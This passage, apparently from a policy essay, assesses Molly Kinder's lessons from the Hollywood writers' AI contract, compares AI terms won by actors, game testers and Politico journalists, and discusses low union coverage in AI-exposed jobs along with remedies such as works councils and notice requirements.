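She also calls the contract's limits on generative AI the first of their kind in any collective agreement. Christy Hoffman, general secretary of UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, told her about an earlier case in the Brookings podcast *Workers must have a seat at the AI bargaining table* (2025). Hoffman started out operating a lathe in a jet engine factory. In the early 1980s, as numerically controlled machines were arriving, she helped negotiate a "new technology clause" there, and she thinks much of its language is still relevant. The writers may well have been first on generative AI, but unions have bargained over technology for more than 40 years. This qualifies the claim of novelty but helps Kinder's larger argument, since the factory workers had what Hoffman describes as a very strong union, but neither the writers'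 visibility nor a copyright rule on their side.

Kinder's advice to shape AI rather than ban it is harder to test. She calls this approach "instrumental" to the writers' success, but the guild had asked for a ban on AI training and dropped the demand only when the studios refused. A good test of whether moderation helped would compare the guild with a similar union that held out for a full ban. Kinder and colleagues go further in their October 2024 report, writing that the guild "opted to support the use of AI technology in principle". That overstates the guild's support, since its members mostly disliked AI and tolerated it on certain terms.

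Kinder's most hopeful lesson is that workers who feel safe will find uses for AI that managers would have missed. She gives no example from a writers' room, and writers on a weekly rate have a reason to keep quiet about anything that saves time. The better evidence comes from outside Hollywood, including research Kinder cites showing that new technology works better when the people who will use it help to introduce it. Hoffman described a Finnish banking union that took part in a year of workshops and training on AI. She said everyone was happy with the result, even though many of their jobs changed dramatically, but this is a single account from the leader of a different union.

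The guild acted before its employers did, and Kinder urges other unions to do the same. The Communications Workers of America (CWA) published AI principles within months of the writers' deal. But the guild's timing was lucky, because a union can't choose when a new technology arrives. Some workers have already missed the chance to act first. Hoffman said in July 2025 that customer service workers across the world were reporting staff cuts.

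The last lesson is to keep talking between contracts. The writers' guild has to request its meetings with the studios, and those meetings did not lead to payment for AI training. Actors in television animation have gone a little further. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for TV Animation* (2025) describes mandatory, regularly scheduled meetings with producers, which also cover how to track the use of digital replicas (AI copies of a performer's voice or likeness). Both kinds of meeting mainly give the union information, which is most useful to a union strong enough to act on it.

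### The Great Mismatch

Kinder calls the writers' success "something of a best-case scenario" and says that few unionised workers can bargain for a whole sector, as the guild does. Most workers in jobs exposed to AI have no union.

In TIME's *The AI Revolution Is Coming for Your Non-Union Job* (2024), Kinder, Mark Muro and Xavier de Souza Briggs write that the occupations AI is most likely to disrupt are also the least likely to have unions or another form of representation, a problem they call the Great Mismatch. According to their October 2024 report with Sifan Liu, 10% of all workers and 6% of private-sector workers were union members in 2023. In finance, where exposure to AI is high, they put union representation at only 1%. They are especially worried about clerical workers, most of whom are women. They note that legal secretaries and HR assistants have no equivalent of the "Fight for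 15" campaign for a higher minimum wage.

Kinder first gave these figures in her April 2024 report, where she wrote that unions "represented" 10% of workers and 6% of those in the private sector. She used the same word for the 6% in Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers, generative AI, and the future of work*. Both figures are membership rates. The representation rate also includes people who have not joined a union but whose jobs a union contract covers. It is the better measure here because a contract's AI terms normally protect everyone it covers. The table's percentages come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2024) and *Union Members* (2026).

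| Workers | Members, 2023 | Represented, 2023 | Members, 2025 | Represented, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.0% | 11.2% | 10.0% | 11.2% |
| Private sector | 6.0% | 6.9% | 5.9% | 6.8% |
| Finance | 1.2% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Professional and technical services | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| Office and administrative support | 8.8% | 9.9% | 8.7% | 9.9% |
| Film and sound recording | 12.1% | 12.5% | 11.0% | 12.8% |
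| Education, training and library | 32.7% | 36.5% | 32.5% | 35.9% |

The mismatch has not narrowed since Kinder described it. (The 2025 figures lack October, because of the federal government shutdown, so small changes mean little.)

In the July 2025 podcast Kinder put the point more strongly, saying that "95% plus" of American workers in the jobs AI will change most are not union members. Her figure is right for computing and for business and financial occupations, where about 4% of workers belonged to a union in 2023. It is a little too high for office and administrative support, one of the groups most at risk according to her own research, where nearly 9% of workers were members. The difference matters because unions represented about 1.6 million office and administrative workers in 2025, and each of their contracts could in principle include AI terms.

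On the bureau's measure, unions represent only about one in eight workers in film and sound recording, which is surprising because Kinder attributes part of the writers' success to "a unionized industry". The estimate comes from a small sample and covers many jobs besides those on a film set. Still, it suggests that high union membership across an industry matters less than having nearly everyone in a crucial occupation in the same union. Workers in an industry as thinly unionised as finance could perhaps have a strong union of that kind, but they would have to build it first.

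### What other unions have won

The actors had the best chance of copying the writers, since they bargain with the same studios. Their 2026 negotiations opened on 9 February, paused in mid-March and ended in a deal on 2 May, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). Like the writers before them, they settled without a strike and accepted a four-year contract. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) says the union accepted the extra year the studios wanted only once the employers "made it worthwhile to members". Of the members who voted, 91.42% approved the contract.

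The most prominent AI terms cover "synthetics", AI-generated characters that look like real people but are not recognisable as any actual performer. The studios accepted a principle "strongly favoring human performances", according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). They said they do not intend to use a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", even compared with a digital replica of a real actor. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, argued in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* that this considerably narrows the use of synthetics, because replicas can do nearly everything synthetics can. Studios need an actor's consent to use a replica and must pay the actor, but a synthetic has no corresponding performer whose consent they would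 need.

"Significant additional value" is a vague test that a studio can usually claim to have met. But the remedy is stronger than the writers'. If a studio breaks these promises, the union can seek damages in arbitration that may exceed what a human actor would have earned.

Some of the actors' terms closely resemble the writers'. A studio that uses a replica it did not create, such as one the performer already had, must now pay at least a performer's day rate, plus residuals where a human performance would have earned them. Like the rule on AI drafts, this makes it harder for studios to use AI just to pay less. The clause on AI training is nearly identical to the one in the writers' 2026 contract, but it covers performances instead of scripts.

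The resemblance between the writers' and actors' contracts is the best evidence that AI terms can spread from one union to another. TV Technology's *SAG-AFTRA, Studios Reach Tentative Agreement* (2026) notes that the actors settled about a month after the writers. But the same studios signed both contracts, so they may simply have offered the actors what they had already conceded to the writers. Sean Astin, the president of the actors' union, said the deal built on the gains of the 2023 contracts, but the union's account does not credit the writers.

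In other respects the two unions' protections differ a good deal:

- **Refusing AI.** A studio can't require a writer to use a text-generating program. It can refuse to hire an actor who won't agree to a digital replica, as SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024) told members. Since 2026 it has needed a business reason to ask for a scan, but it does not automatically have to disclose the reason.
- **Strikes.** Studios may not use an actor's replica during a strike where its use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work. The writers' AI article doesn't expressly stop a studio from generating scripts during a strike.
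- **Training.** Actors have won more from advertisers than either union has won from the studios. Advertisers need SAG-AFTRA's consent before they let a third party use commercials to train AI, according to No Film School's *SAG Lays Out What AI Protections It Will Seek In The Future*. Crabtree-Ireland said there that the actors could not get this from the studios in 2023 despite striking for over four months. SAG-AFTRA's *2025 Commercials Contracts* calls these its first restrictions on using performers' work for training.

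The strike clause deserves more attention from other unions than it has received. A strike works only if the employer can't get the work done without the strikers, and AI could do that work. A union that still has some bargaining power could use that power to keep employers from replacing its members with AI during the next strike.

Outside Hollywood, the CWA reached an AI agreement with Microsoft in December 2023 for about 300 video-game testers at ZeniMax. Microsoft must notify the union when AI may affect its members' work, and must bargain over those effects if the union asks. The agreement came less than three months after the writers' deal, but its broader commitments draw on Microsoft's own AI principles and do not resemble the writers' rules on pay and credit. The testers did not strike for it. Microsoft had promised the CWA in 2022 that it would stay neutral on organising at Activision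 Blizzard. It needed regulators to approve its purchase of that company at the time, which gave it a stronger reason to please a union than most employers have.

Politico's journalists have a contract that requires 60 days' notice of AI that would substantially affect their duties, and human oversight when the newsroom uses AI to gather news. In late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract with two AI products, one that summarised live political events and one that wrote reports for subscribers. The journalists' union enforced these terms while bargaining with a single employer, so this kind of protection does not require sectoral bargaining, in which one agreement is negotiated for a whole industry.

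The writers' procedural protections seem the easiest for other workers to copy. Game testers and journalists won notice and a right to bargain. The pay rule, the writers' most valuable protection, is much harder to copy because it relies on a contract that sets a price for each kind of script. That let the two sides agree which price applies to an AI draft. A paralegal on a salary has no separate fee for a first draft, so her union would have to protect her job or her hours directly. Employers are likely to resist that more than a duty to give notice.

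### Do limits on AI only delay better tools?

Some critics think the writers set a bad example. A 2023 essay in Techdirt argued that limits like theirs only delay better tools. If so, other workers who copied the writers would protect themselves at the expense of everyone who buys what they make.

The objection assumes that the tools employers adopt will be better. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technology" for automation that displaces workers without improving productivity or quality much. Kinder's Brookings report applies the idea to Hollywood, citing Raphael Bob-Waksberg, the creator of "BoJack Horseman", who feared that AI writing would become just good enough, and cheap enough, to crowd out better work. An employer can profit from such a tool if it saves more in wages than it loses in sales, even though viewers get worse programmes.

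The writers' pay rule targets this kind of automation by removing most of the saving from a mediocre AI draft. The Techdirt argument is stronger against terms that would block a tool even when it improves the product. A consent rule can do that if a union refuses. A tool might also start out mediocre and improve because people use it, so limiting its use could do real harm. But the writers' contract is a poor example of the problem because it leaves studios free to experiment.

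### Remedies for workers without a union

Kinder's first remedy is to make it easier to form a union. Federal reform had stalled in the Senate when she wrote in 2024, and she thought the states were more likely to act soon. She also wants sectoral bargaining and works councils, which are bodies of elected employees that an employer must consult on workplace changes. Both would need new laws and would meet resistance from employers and some unions. As a smaller step, she suggests sectoral bargaining over AI alone.

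Works councils would give workers a say before the employer introduces the technology, which the writers did not get. Hoffman said that German councils are entitled to information and to help understanding a new system. They can ultimately block it but rarely do, because they want the business to succeed. She once proposed that employers give workers three months' notice of AI, and a German company's representative replied that the company could never get away with so little notice.

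In their October 2024 report, Kinder and colleagues draw American models from California. The state's Fast Food Council, created by a 2023 law, brings together representatives of workers and employers to set standards for the industry. A similar council for AI would have the guild's advantage of setting terms for a whole industry at once. During the pandemic, Los Angeles set up health councils of frontline workers who could meet managers and report problems directly to public officials. Councils like these could help enforce rules on AI.

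The same report suggests that governments set an example as employers and make their contracts and grants conditional on giving workers a voice. This is a sensible place to start, since about a third of public employees already belong to unions. But many of them have no legal right to strike, so they would have to win terms on AI without the writers' main source of leverage.

Kinder also hopes employers will behave better. Her reports cite voluntary guidelines from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and a 2023 partnership between Microsoft and the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation. The Microsoft partnership aims to educate workers about AI and bring their views into its development. It may improve some products, but it gives workers at other companies nothing to enforce. In October 2024 Kinder and her co-authors acknowledged that no standard yet existed for what a good employer should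 do with AI. In their TIME essay, they wrote more bluntly that almost none of the companies developing or using AI were engaging workers.

Little had changed by July 2025. Kinder told Hoffman that politicians from Bernie Sanders to Steve Bannon were now taking an interest in AI and jobs, but she still described low union membership, the absence of works councils and a weak safety net as unsolved problems in the United States. Her emphasis has since moved towards people who lose their jobs. By June 2026 she was discussing in Platformer how to help displaced knowledge workers, which is a different task from giving employees control over the tools they use.

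Hoffman would reject part of Kinder's list. She said she would "not ever be persuaded" to accept alternatives to unions, and she was sceptical of workplace technology committees modelled on health and safety committees. She wants the law to remove obstacles to bargaining, require notice of AI and make dismissals more expensive. She also favours tax incentives for employers who retrain staff for other jobs in the company.

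Her doubts about committees are well founded, because a committee that can only discuss AI would give workers little more than the annual meetings the writers turned down in 2023. But union membership has fallen from 20.1% of workers in 1983 to 10%, and people in jobs exposed to AI can't wait for it to recover. A legal right to notice and severance pay, which Kinder and Hoffman could probably agree on, would help them now, whether or not they join a union.
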